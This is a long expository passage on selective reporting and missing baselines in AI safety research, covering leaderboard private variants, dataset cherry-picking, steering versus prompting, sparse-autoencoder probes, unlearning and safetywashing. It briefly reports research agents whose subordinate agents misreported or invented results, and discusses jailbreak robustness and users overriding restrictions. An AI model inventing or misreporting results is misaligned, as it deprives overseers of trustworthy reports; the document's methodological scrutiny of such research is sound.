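Results on different benchmarks of harmful prompts are usually correlated, so selecting the best one inflates the reported effect less. If every pair of results has correlation $\rho$, each result is the sum of a part they all share and a separate part with variance $1-\rho$. The shared part moves all the results together, so selection gains nothing from it, and the expected best result shrinks to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be if the results were independent. The best of ten falls from 3.1 to 2.2 points at $\rho = 0.5$, and to about 1 point at $\rho =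 0.9$. The chance of at least one false positive also falls, to somewhere between 5% and 40%.

But correlation also makes agreement between benchmarks less convincing, because a model from one lucky training run may well look good on all of them. The average of ten results with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 is only about as precise as the average of 1.8 independent results.

The last column of the table, where the correlation is 0.5, covers the common case in which researchers compare $k$ variants with a single measurement of the baseline. Any luck in that measurement affects every comparison. Unequal tuning can also inflate the difference between methods. If two methods are equally good, the best of 20 runs of one will beat a single run of the other by 2.6 points on average. If the best of 20 runs were reported for each, the expected difference would be zero, although both scores would still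 be too high.

### Private variants and chosen datasets

A well-documented case of selective reporting in general machine learning involves Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by how much people like their answers. Anyone can submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers could test several variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

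To measure how much chance variation developers could exploit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is roughly what chance should produce. The reported intervals are about ±21 points. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. On the same assumptions, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points above their true level.

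Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper reports it inconsistently. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. The lower figure is easier to reconcile with the experiment. Luck alone would raise the best of 20 scores by about 20 points, and real differences in quality between the simulated variants could account for the rest.

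"The Leaderboard Illusion" does not measure how much Meta or anyone else actually gained, because the final scores of other developers' private variants were not available. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. The paper recommends that the leaderboard permanently publish every score and cap the number of private variants, for example at three per developer at a time. Publishing every score seems more important, because a developer limited to three variants could still gain about 9 points by testing three identical copies and reporting only the best score.

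Because methods perform differently on different datasets, authors can also make a method look better by choosing which datasets to report. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods by their errors on a broad set of standard datasets. They then searched for the small group of datasets that made each method look best. With four datasets, which they describe as typical of the field, 46% of the methods could come first and 77% could finish in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. The risk of wrongly naming a method the best fell by about 40% with six datasets instead of three, but 77% of the methods could still make the top three.

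One of the methods, Informer, ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth depending on the dataset, but it could come first on a well-chosen set of five datasets. These figures are worst cases found by a deliberate search. They indicate how far authors could change the rankings by choosing datasets, but not how often forecasters do this.

If a method really is better on the four chosen datasets, repeating the experiment on them will confirm the result. The error is in generalising from those four to other datasets. The invented paper would have this problem if it reported only the 12-point effect on benchmark A, which is statistically solid, and left out the 1-point effect on B.

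*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a shared collection of datasets, shows how selecting datasets can make a harmful change look like an improvement. The paper modifies a standard way of comparing time series by discarding the first quarter of every series, a change it calls obviously not clever. The truncated version beat the original on all 20 datasets picked for the demonstration, but results on the whole collection confirmed that the change was a bad idea. The paper adds that outsiders have essentially no way to tell whether researchers chose their subset of datasets before or after seeing the results.

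### Registered reports

These demonstrations show how much selective reporting could inflate results. To estimate how often it happens, psychologists have compared ordinary papers with registered reports. For a registered report, the journal reviews the introduction and methods before researchers collect or analyse the data, and if it accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

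The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. Let $\pi$ be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let power be the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. The expected share of positive results is

$$\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi) \times 0.05$$

If every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, 80% of the results would be positive. To reach 96%, psychologists would need at least 96% power and almost all of their hypotheses would have to be true. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that statistical power in the field is notoriously low, so the high rate probably reflects under-reporting of negative results. The 44% in registered reports is more plausible, because with 80% power it would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true.

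Selection may not explain the whole gap. Researchers might prefer registered reports for riskier hypotheses or for replications of doubtful findings, which would lower the share of positive results without any change in reporting. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens call reduced bias a plausible factor.

Preregistration is a weaker arrangement, in which authors post a dated plan before the study but no journal promises to publish the outcome. Evidence from psychology is mixed on whether preregistration alone lowers the share of positive results. This isn't surprising, since authors can still leave a disappointing study unpublished, and they can depart from the plan if nobody compares it with the paper.

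Preregistration may be an even weaker safeguard in machine learning, because a team can often run an experiment in a day and register it afterwards. It would be a stronger safeguard if someone else ran the evaluation, or if the evaluation used prompts the team had never seen.

### Attack papers and developer reports

*EvalSafetyGap* argues that in safety research, the direction of the bias may depend on who is publishing. The paper reviews research on AI evaluation and safety failures published between 2018 and June 2026. The reviewers found 2,734 records, removed 527 duplicates, screened the rest by title and abstract, and assessed 389 studies in more depth. They kept 373 and sorted them into eight topics, including jailbreaks, benchmark validity and governance. They did not pool the results, because the studies differed in their attacks, judges and numbers of attempts, and so estimated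 different things. When a study omitted such details, they took only a narrower qualitative claim from it. They mention screening by a second, independent reviewer as a possible future addition, which suggests that only one person screened each record.

According to the review, researchers who study attacks have reason to publish new attacks that work. Failed attacks, the effort spent tuning successful ones, and negative replications are more likely to go unreported. Developers have the opposite incentive, so their safety reports may emphasise the defences they evaluated and leave out attacks they never ran or results that are difficult to disclose. If this is right, attack papers make models look too easy to break, while developers' reports make them look too safe. Averaging the two would not reliably cancel the biases, because no one knows how large they are and the two kinds of publication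 often measure different things.

The incentives make this plausible, but the reviewers argue for it in their discussion of limitations without measuring it. Researchers could test it by comparing attack papers with developer reports on the same model version, using the same number of attempts and the same judge.

The review includes some evidence on which robustness figures are public for ten well-known models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 4. The reviewers found a directly reported figure for robustness to a single attack attempt for seven models, but to 100 attempts for only two. This fits the suspicion that the less flattering number is harder to find, but it doesn't show that developers hid results, because they may never have run the longer test. The count is also uncertain, since one table in the review marks eight of the 100-attempt figures as estimates and another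 marks only one.

Developers can also choose which studies to report. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work for AI systems that write research papers. Because these papers are cheap to produce, a company can submit many to conferences and announce only the acceptances. Readers can then learn little from an acceptance about how reliably the system does good research.

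Kirgis and colleagues also mention a small discrepancy involving a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI had publicised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. The example concerns a capability rather than a defence, so it is at most weak evidence about how developers report safety results.

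### Looking for traces of selection

The most direct way to detect selective reporting is to compare a paper with the plan its authors registered in advance. This can reveal a dropped outcome or a switched analysis without any statistics. Navaie's registered plan, for example, shows that his ten papers are part of a larger planned sample. If no plan exists, reviewers have to look for statistical signs of selection across many results.

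A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its standard error. Without selection, precise studies cluster around the true effect and imprecise ones scatter evenly on both sides, which gives the plot its funnel shape. Suppose a method reduces harmful compliance by 2 points, and authors publish only statistically significant improvements. A study with a standard error of 2 points must find a reduction of at least 3.9 points to be published, and the published ones average about 5. Studies with a standard error of half a point nearly always reach significance, and they average about 2 points, the true effect. The published imprecise studies therefore all overstate the effect, which makes the plot asymmetric. Asymmetry can also have causes other than selective reporting. For instance, smaller studies, which are less precise, may use weaker models on which the method works better.

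A p-curve is the distribution of the p-values below 0.05. If a method has no effect, p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of the significant ones will be below 0.025. If the effect is real and the studies have 50% power, about 78% will be. A cluster just below 0.05 suggests p-hacking.

The standard reading of a p-curve assumes that authors publish every result that passes the significance threshold. If they instead run ten independent tests of a useless method and publish only the smallest p-value, 56% of the significant p-values they publish will be below 0.025, compared with 50% if they published every significant result. The p-curve then looks slightly like that of a real effect.

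A test for excess significance checks whether a set of studies contains more significant results than their statistical power would predict. A post on the blog Replication Index discusses a set of seven tests that were all significant. The confidence interval for their power ran from 5% to 57%, but even if each test had 57% power, the chance that all seven would be significant is $0.57^7$, or about 2%. The post also considers the objection that critics can be selective too. If someone checks many papers for excess significance and writes only about the suspicious ones, each p-value is still valid, but readers will get an exaggerated idea of how common the problem is.

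These statistical methods are hard to apply to most safety papers because they need standard errors or p-values, which few papers seem to report, judging by the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed. Readers can sometimes calculate a standard error from the compliance rates and the number of prompts. But if a paper reports only the best of five training runs, the relevant variation is between runs, which readers can't estimate from one run.

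Better reporting of uncertainty would solve only part of the problem. If most papers used the same 500 prompts, their standard errors would be similar and a funnel plot would have almost no vertical spread. P-curves and tests for excess significance look for selection by p-value, but safety researchers may simply choose the largest improvement. These techniques also won't reliably detect when researchers choose benchmarks on which their safety method really works.

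Records of the research process are much more informative about selective reporting than published results are. The leaderboard's published rankings omitted the private model variants, so Singh and colleagues found them by collecting contests from the leaderboard.

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Before sharing any results, they asked their collaborators for predictions, and seven of the 11 who responded expected the agents to p-hack or cherry-pick. Kirgis and colleagues then read the raw model calls and all the code that the agents had saved. They found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. In five instances,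 subordinate agents misreported or invented results, but the main agent caught the error each time.

That is reassuring, but it is based on very few runs and a fairly narrow definition. One expert reviewer thought the results he was grading came from choices made after the fact, and some collaborators considered it similar to reward hacking when the agents settled too early for a negative result.

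### When selection is ordinary development

Developers could reply that much of this selection is a normal part of building models, since they train several candidates and keep the best. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers commonly have to choose between several final candidates, each better at different tasks.

The reply is correct to the extent that the candidates really differ. Suppose their true quality varies with standard deviation $\tau$, and each measurement adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If both follow normal distributions, the winner's measured score will exceed the average by a margin of which, on average, a share of

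$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

is real. With ten candidates and both standard deviations equal to 2 points, the winner appears to be 4.4 points better than the average candidate. Half of this is a real improvement, which the developers achieved by choosing well, and the other half is luck.

To separate the two, the developers can settle on one model and then measure it again on fresh data. In this example, it would score about 2.2 points above average. If the candidates had all been equally good, it would score about average. Developers can try as many candidates as they like before this measurement, provided they report the result whatever it is. If they dislike the result and pick another candidate, they need fresh data again.

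*EvalSafetyGap* describes a similar check on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Researchers at Scale AI wrote new problems of the same style and difficulty and tested a range of models on both sets. Some leading models did about as well on the new problems, while some Phi and Mistral models did noticeably worse. A drop like this suggests that the old score was too high. Selection is one possible explanation, but the models may also have seen the old problems during training, which was the study's main concern.

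To check a published score, a new test also has to use the same model. Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena doesn't guarantee that the version on its leaderboard is the one available to the public, so a new test of the public version may not test the model that received the published score.

The new evidence needed to test a claim depends on its scope. If developers claim that a particular model complies with fewer harmful requests of the kind in benchmark A, new prompts of that kind are enough. If they claim that the model is safer more generally, they need a benchmark that they did not use to choose it. If researchers claim that a training method makes models safer, they need new training runs, because a model from a lucky run is better than the method usually produces and may keep its advantage on every new set of prompts.

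## Experiments that add the missing baseline

An audit can record that a paper lacks a simple baseline, but finding out what that baseline would have scored requires an experiment. Researchers have run such experiments for several families of methods, adding a comparison that the original papers lacked and measuring everything in the same way. A replication, by contrast, repeats the original comparison. By far the most evidence concerns steering, where researchers have spent nearly two years responding to one missing baseline.

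### Steering and prompting

Each layer of a language model produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Activation steering changes these numbers directly. The simplest version, difference-in-means, averages the activations on texts that contain some concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. Researchers add the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes, which shifts its answers towards the concept. A steering factor controls how strong this shift is.

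A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply vectors without needing labelled texts. It is a separate, shallow network that learns to reconstruct the model's activations by combining only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Many features seem to correspond to a recognisable concept, so a researcher can look up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, and strengthen it.

These methods were proposed as a way to control models that would take little compute, be adjustable and be easier to interpret than retraining. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared them with prompting and fine-tuning, which developers would normally try first. They used two of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and steered each at two layers. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features. Each concept had 144 training examples.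 Another language model wrote the half that contained the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the half that didn't. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, which went before the user's request.

Each method then answered ten ordinary requests per concept. A judge model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept ($C$), addressed the request ($I$) and was fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

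$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A model that just repeats "bridge" therefore scores zero. The first five rows of the table come from this experiment, and the rest come from later papers that used the same test.

| Method | 2B model, layer 10 | 2B model, layer 20 | 9B model, layer 20 | 9B model, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
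| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| RePS, single vector (2025) | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| RePS, best variant (2025) | 0.798 | 0.805 | 0.892 | 0.759 |
| A-PSR (2026) | – | 0.871 | 1.120 | – |

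Prompting scored 0.894 and SAE steering 0.165, averaged over the four layers. If anything, the tuning favored steering. For every concept, Wu, Arora and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering factors on five of the requests and scored it on the other five. Prompting had no comparable setting to tune. Because the scored requests weren't used to choose the factor, the tuning should have improved steering's performance rather than just raising its score by chance.

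So turning up an SAE feature was not a competitive way to control a model, at least for these concepts. The strongest steering method in the original experiment was Wu, Arora and colleagues' own ReFT-r1, which learns its vector from example answers. It performed almost as well as prompting on the smaller model at layer 10, but much worse than prompting on the larger one.

### The defence of sparse autoencoders

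Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because Gemma's developers trained the model to follow instructions, but they accept that the comparison matters for most practical uses. A developer choosing a method has little reason to care why prompting, the cheaper option, works.

Their stronger objection is to AxBench's feature labels, which came from an automatic labelling system. If a label is wrong, turning up the feature will produce the wrong concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues had conceded that poor labels explained at least part of the low SAE scores. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag posts by topic. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and mostly inactive on others, and kept the 50 best matches. On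 several forums, steering with these features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench.

That large improvement suggests that 0.165 underestimates what SAE features can do, but the new scores come from an easier task. In AxBench, the method has to produce a given concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure picks concepts for which the SAE has a good feature. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench, where it was measured on different concepts and layers. When they reran prompting on their own labels, its score rose too, possibly because the labels were simpler. LoRA's score might rise for the same reason, so testing the claim "on par with LoRA" requires rerunning LoRA in their setup.

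The paper's full title states that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but its text says they are still not fully competitive with prompting, so anyone who reads only the title would get the main comparison backwards.

### Methods that caught up

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS to improve the steering vectors. RePS trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the answer with the concept more likely than the other when the vector is added, and less likely when the vector's direction is removed from the activations.

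The best RePS variants scored higher than prompting on the 2B model, but not on the larger ones. On Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, the best RePS scores were 1.230 and 1.269, while prompting scored 1.486 and 1.547. Wu, Yu and colleagues ran 168 tuning experiments for each combination of training objective and method on these models, so a lack of tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. Prompting seems to benefit more than steering from a better model. That is a problem for steering if the pattern continues, because current frontier models are far more capable than any Gemma model in these tests.

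Choosing a steering factor can mean sampling hundreds of answers for every vector. To address this, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train the factor together with the vector. They also apply the steering only to the prompt, not to the answer as the model writes it. In their tests on AxBench, this method outperformed conventional steering vectors. That comparison helps readers choose among steering vectors, but it doesn't help them decide whether to use a vector or an instruction.

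One method beat prompting on the 9B model by imitating prompting's effect on the model's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that an instruction changes activations strongly at some tokens (words or pieces of words) and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. Their method learns a vector for every layer and a gate that sets how much of it to add at each token, and they train both to reproduce the changes that an instruction would cause. This version, A-PSR, scored 1.120 on the 9B model at layer 20, against 1.075 for prompting and 1.091 for HyperSteer, an earlier method in which a second network generates the vectors.

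The prompting score comes from the AxBench paper rather than a new run. The difference is 0.045 on a two-point scale, small enough that rerunning prompting with the same judge at the same time would be worthwhile. The improvement came from stronger expression of the concept, and on the 2B model the answers also addressed the request noticeably less well.

The lead mostly disappeared when Heyman and Vandeputte measured how often models obeyed formatting instructions, such as a required number of sections. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting achieved 85.7% and the best steering method 71.9%. The comparison is partly unfair to steering, because a single vector for "use several sections" can't specify how many. With instructions of that type excluded, one version of A-PSR beat prompting on three of four models.

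The results from combining the two approaches are probably more useful. Steering plus an instruction raised accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8% on one model and from 61.8% to 85.5% on another, although the answers became less coherent. A paper that only compares a method with prompting can miss this kind of gain, because a method that performs worse than an instruction may still improve results when combined with it.

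### Counting the side effects

The AxBench score covers relevance and fluency but no other side effects. A vector that makes a model mention bridges might also make it worse at mathematics or more willing to answer harmful requests. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models for side effects, using 11 measures that cover fluency, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, refusals, social bias and truthfulness. They rescaled the measures to a common range, averaged the losses, and plotted the average against the strength of the concept in the answers.

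They also include a random control, which is difference-in-means with the training texts shuffled so that the vector no longer corresponds to the concept. Few papers seem to have this placebo-like baseline.

Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on average. A-PSR, which had beaten prompting on AxBench, is an example of this trade-off. The table shows changes from the unsteered 2B model, with all ratings on a scale from 0 to 2.

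| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

A-PSR gains about 0.36 more than the tailored prompt on the concept and loses about 0.37 more on relevance. Yang and colleagues don't dismiss steering, because it can express the concept more strongly than prompting does. Someone who needs that strength and can tolerate less relevant answers might reasonably choose A-PSR.

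The rows for the two prompts show how much a result can depend on the choice of simple baseline. A language model wrote a tailored prompt for each concept, while the fixed prompt is one template with the concept filled in. LoRA gains more than the fixed prompt on the concept, with the same loss in relevance and almost the same loss in fluency, so a paper that used only the fixed prompt could report that LoRA beats prompting. Compared with the tailored prompt, LoRA gains 0.12 more on the concept but loses almost three times as much relevance. An effect record should therefore include the prompt itself, or at least how the authors obtained it, rather than only stating that the paper compared its method with prompting.

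The average of 11 side effects can hide large losses on individual measures. For A-PSR on the 9B model, the average is 0.12, which could mean a loss of 0.12 on every measure, or a loss of 0.66 on two measures and none on the rest. A safety team would want to know if one of those two were the refusal of harmful requests. Yang and colleagues report that the ranking of methods varies between measures, so the overall comparison with prompting is more informative than any single average.

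AxBench's concepts come from a sample of SAE features and are mostly not safety behaviours, so its scores don't show whether steering is a good way to make a model refuse or stop flattering its users. Heyman and Vandeputte tested three undesirable traits, including sycophancy, by steering models towards them. At equal coherence, A-PSR produced the traits slightly more strongly than prompting on two models and clearly more strongly on a third (83.9 against 71.6 out of 100). A vector that turned every answer into nonsense would score very well on harmfulness, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that papers using steering for safety concentrate on harmfulness and refusal rates and neglect whether the answers remain coherent.

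### Detecting concepts with sparse autoencoders

A safety team might also use a model's activations to monitor whether a user's request is harmful or whether the model is about to say something it represents as false. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. An SAE feature could serve the same purpose if it were active exactly when the monitored concept was present.

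AxBench tested this too, by measuring how often each method ranked a random text with a concept above a random text without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes averaged 0.940 and difference-in-means 0.942, while SAE features averaged 0.695. When Wu, Arora and colleagues used labelled examples instead of published descriptions to choose the SAE features, the average rose to 0.917, so most of the SAEs' deficit came from picking the wrong feature. The features chosen with labelled examples were no better for steering, scoring 0.157 compared with 0.165 for those chosen by description.

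A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model's activations, reached 0.914, which makes all these scores less impressive. A method can evidently do well on this test by detecting vocabulary, so a high score is weak evidence that it has found a concept inside the model.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made the most thorough comparison of probes on SAE features with ordinary probes. It used more than a hundred classification datasets and concentrated on conditions where SAEs might help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets, and a paper could have reported only those wins without stating anything false.

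Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues instead tested whether having SAE probes available would improve a practitioner's results. For each dataset, a selection procedure chose the most promising method, once from ordinary methods alone and once with SAE probes included. Adding the probes brought no consistent improvement. This design guards against the selection problem in the previous section, because a researcher can't know in advance on which datasets the SAE probe will happen to do best. The team also examined some apparent successes of SAEs, such as finding faulty labels in a dataset, and got similar results with simpler methods.

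Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to safety. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better than SAE probes, especially on the unfamiliar requests, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority. The result is more persuasive than an outside critique because the team had built and released many of the SAEs that other researchers use, including the ones in AxBench.

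The main objection to these experiments, made in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025), is that they test SAEs on the wrong task. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to think of the concept first, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without labels and might therefore reveal a problem that nobody had anticipated.

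The reply is good, and it narrows the claim considerably. The early case for SAEs included control and monitoring, and a simpler method currently does as well or better at both. Discovery also needs a baseline, and the obvious one is to ask a language model to suggest patterns in the same texts, then check how many of each method's suggestions hold up on new data. Without such a comparison, the claim about discovery has not been tested against a simpler method, as the claim about steering had not been before AxBench.

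### Unlearning and guardrails

Unlearning methods usually fine-tune a model to make it forget hazardous knowledge. Researchers judge them by how badly the model then answers questions on the subject and how well it still does everything else. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Thaker, Maurya and colleagues pointed out that a guardrail might achieve the same scores. They tried telling the model to behave as if it didn't know the subject, and using a filter to block inputs or outputs about it. On several standard unlearning tests, these guardrails did about as well as fine-tuning.

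A guardrail doesn't remove knowledge from a model, and Thaker, Maurya and colleagues did not present it as a general solution. They showed that the tests can't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that still has it but doesn't reveal it. That may not matter much to a company that serves a model through its own website. But if the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can run it without the instruction or the filter, so only removing the knowledge would help. The original papers therefore measured their outcome correctly, but that outcome doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed, which was the reason to use the more demanding method.

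Later work suggests that fine-tuning often doesn't actually remove information either. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024), Thaker and colleagues made small, harmless changes to popular tests and found cases where the supposedly forgotten information was still accessible. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger were able to recover most of such information from the models they studied. More generally, defences tested only against weak attacks have looked stronger than they were.

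In a similar comparison from the RePS experiments, the more resource-intensive method did have an advantage. Wu, Yu and colleagues applied their vectors in reverse to keep a concept out of the model's answers, and compared this with an instruction to avoid the concept. In the ordinary test, the instruction scored higher on every model, for example 1.258 to 1.031 on the 27B model (higher is better, up to 2). When users tried to override the restriction, the vector scored higher on that model, 0.734 to 0.275. The two tests used different sets of concepts, so the drop in scores between them doesn't cleanly measure the damage done by those attempts.

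Wu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the vectors were more robust than prompting on all four models, which holds if one picks the better layer. On the 2B model, the vector scored 0.808 at one layer and 0.557 at the other, while the instruction scored 0.774. The 9B results have the same pattern. The vectors' advantage is much clearer on the larger models, which makes sense because a model that follows instructions well will also follow a user's instruction to ignore the earlier one.

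An instruction can thus be the best option for ordinary users and the worst for hostile ones. Comparing a safety method with a prompting baseline only on ordinary requests may understate the method's value, while comparing them only under attack may obscure how little the method adds on ordinary requests.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

In all the cases so far, the missing comparison was another method. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safetywashing* that for safety benchmarks, the missing comparison is the model's general capability. Larger, better-trained models score higher on almost everything. If they also score higher on a safety benchmark, a developer can present gains in general capability as progress in safety.

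Their method has two steps. They collect many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and reduce them to one capability score per model with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that best captures the differences between models. They then rank the models by capability and by the safety benchmark and calculate how well the rankings agree. With $n$ models, no ties, and a difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of model $i$, the rank correlation is

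$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the third and fourth models, $\sum d_i^2$ is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

Some well-known benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ratings of how much people like a chatbot's answers. Others did not, such as a test of whether models behave unethically in text-based games. More capable models scored higher on a test of hazardous knowledge, where a low score counts as safe. Ren, Basart and colleagues recommended that benchmark authors report this correlation, and that safety researchers focus on properties that won't improve with general progress.

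The correlation between a safety outcome and general capability helps to show whether the outcome needs specialised safety research or will improve without it. A highly correlated outcome can still be important. If more capable models give fewer false medical answers, patients are safer, whatever the cause.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would also have a correlation of about zero. Noise also lowers the observed correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in a benchmark's scores is real, a true correlation of 0.9 will appear as about 0.45. The estimates are also imprecise when there are few models. With 20 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8, and models from the same developer are not really independent.

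The criticism also applies more to some claims than to others. The correlation matters a great deal when a developer announces that a new model is safer than last year's, because the two models differ in capability. When researchers compare one model before and after refusal training, the untreated baseline already holds most of its capability fixed. They still need to check whether the training changed capability, as the capability tests by Yang and colleagues do for steering.

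That study also shows how the problem can carry over into later work. It groups TruthfulQA under safety and reliability, separately from its tests of knowledge and reasoning. If TruthfulQA mostly measures capability, a method that makes the model less capable may be penalised twice, once in each category.

Gringras and Salahshoor describe *Safetywashing* as the closest precedent for their audit of outdated models. They apply the same kind of comparison in the other direction, to papers on what AI can't do. In both cases, the correction is to place a result on a common scale of capability before drawing a conclusion from it.

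### How far to trust the re-tests

In most of these cases the original measurements were sound. SAE features do steer models, and unlearning does lower test scores. But the original papers had mostly left readers to assume that the method does something a simpler one would not, and the re-tests contradicted that assumption. The added baselines were ordinary. An instruction, a filter and a linear probe were all available at the time of the original experiments.

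The steering papers also suggest that adding a baseline can lead to better methods as well as expose weak ones. After AxBench ranked prompting first, researchers had a score to beat, and the best score for a steering method on the 9B model at layer 20 rose from 0.630 to 1.120 in about 16 months. Some of that gain may come from adapting methods to one judge and one scoring formula, which would explain why their lead over prompting shrank or vanished on other tests.

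It would be a mistake to infer from these cases that most safety methods would fail against a simple baseline. A re-test that overturns a popular claim makes a better paper than one that confirms it, so the published re-tests are themselves a selected sample. Suppose a share $q$ of methods would fail, and that researchers publish a fraction $a$ of the re-tests that find a failure and $b$ of those that don't. The share of failures among published re-tests is

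$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

If 30% of methods would fail a re-test, and researchers publish 80% of the failures but only 20% of the confirmations, then 63% of published re-tests will report a failure. The first three percentages are invented, since nobody knows how many confirmations go unpublished. Researchers also probably choose to re-test the methods they already doubt.

The people who run re-tests have interests too. Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced a benchmark and a steering method in the same paper, and their method performed best among the steering methods. Jørgensen and Hansen defended SAEs using their own labelling procedure. Findings that held up across teams with different interests, such as the strength of prompting on larger models, therefore deserve more weight, although these interests don't make any of the results wrong.

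Large comparisons suffer less from this kind of selection than single re-tests do. When researchers fix a protocol and publish the scores of 20 methods, the confirmations appear in the same table as the failures. AxBench is known for its steering results, but it also found that difference-in-means, one of the simplest ways to use a model's activations, was among the best methods for detecting concepts. A separate paper with only that result might have been harder to publish.

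## Replications of published safety results

A method can lose to a simple baseline even when the paper's measurements are correct. The measurements may also be wrong, and someone has to repeat the experiment to find out. Such repeats seem to be rare for safety papers, and none of the ten in Navaie's pilot cites an independent check of its main claim. Researchers use "replication" for three activities that catch different errors.

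| Activity | What stays the same | Errors it can catch | Errors it can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the released code | Code, data and model | Missing files, reported numbers that the code doesn't produce | Bugs, a badly implemented baseline |
| Reimplementing the method from the paper | Described method and model | Bugs, results that depend on an unstated detail | Flaws in the design, such as a poor judge |
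| Repeating the experiment on newer models | Method, and often the code | Results specific to one model or generation | Measurement flaws that affect every model |

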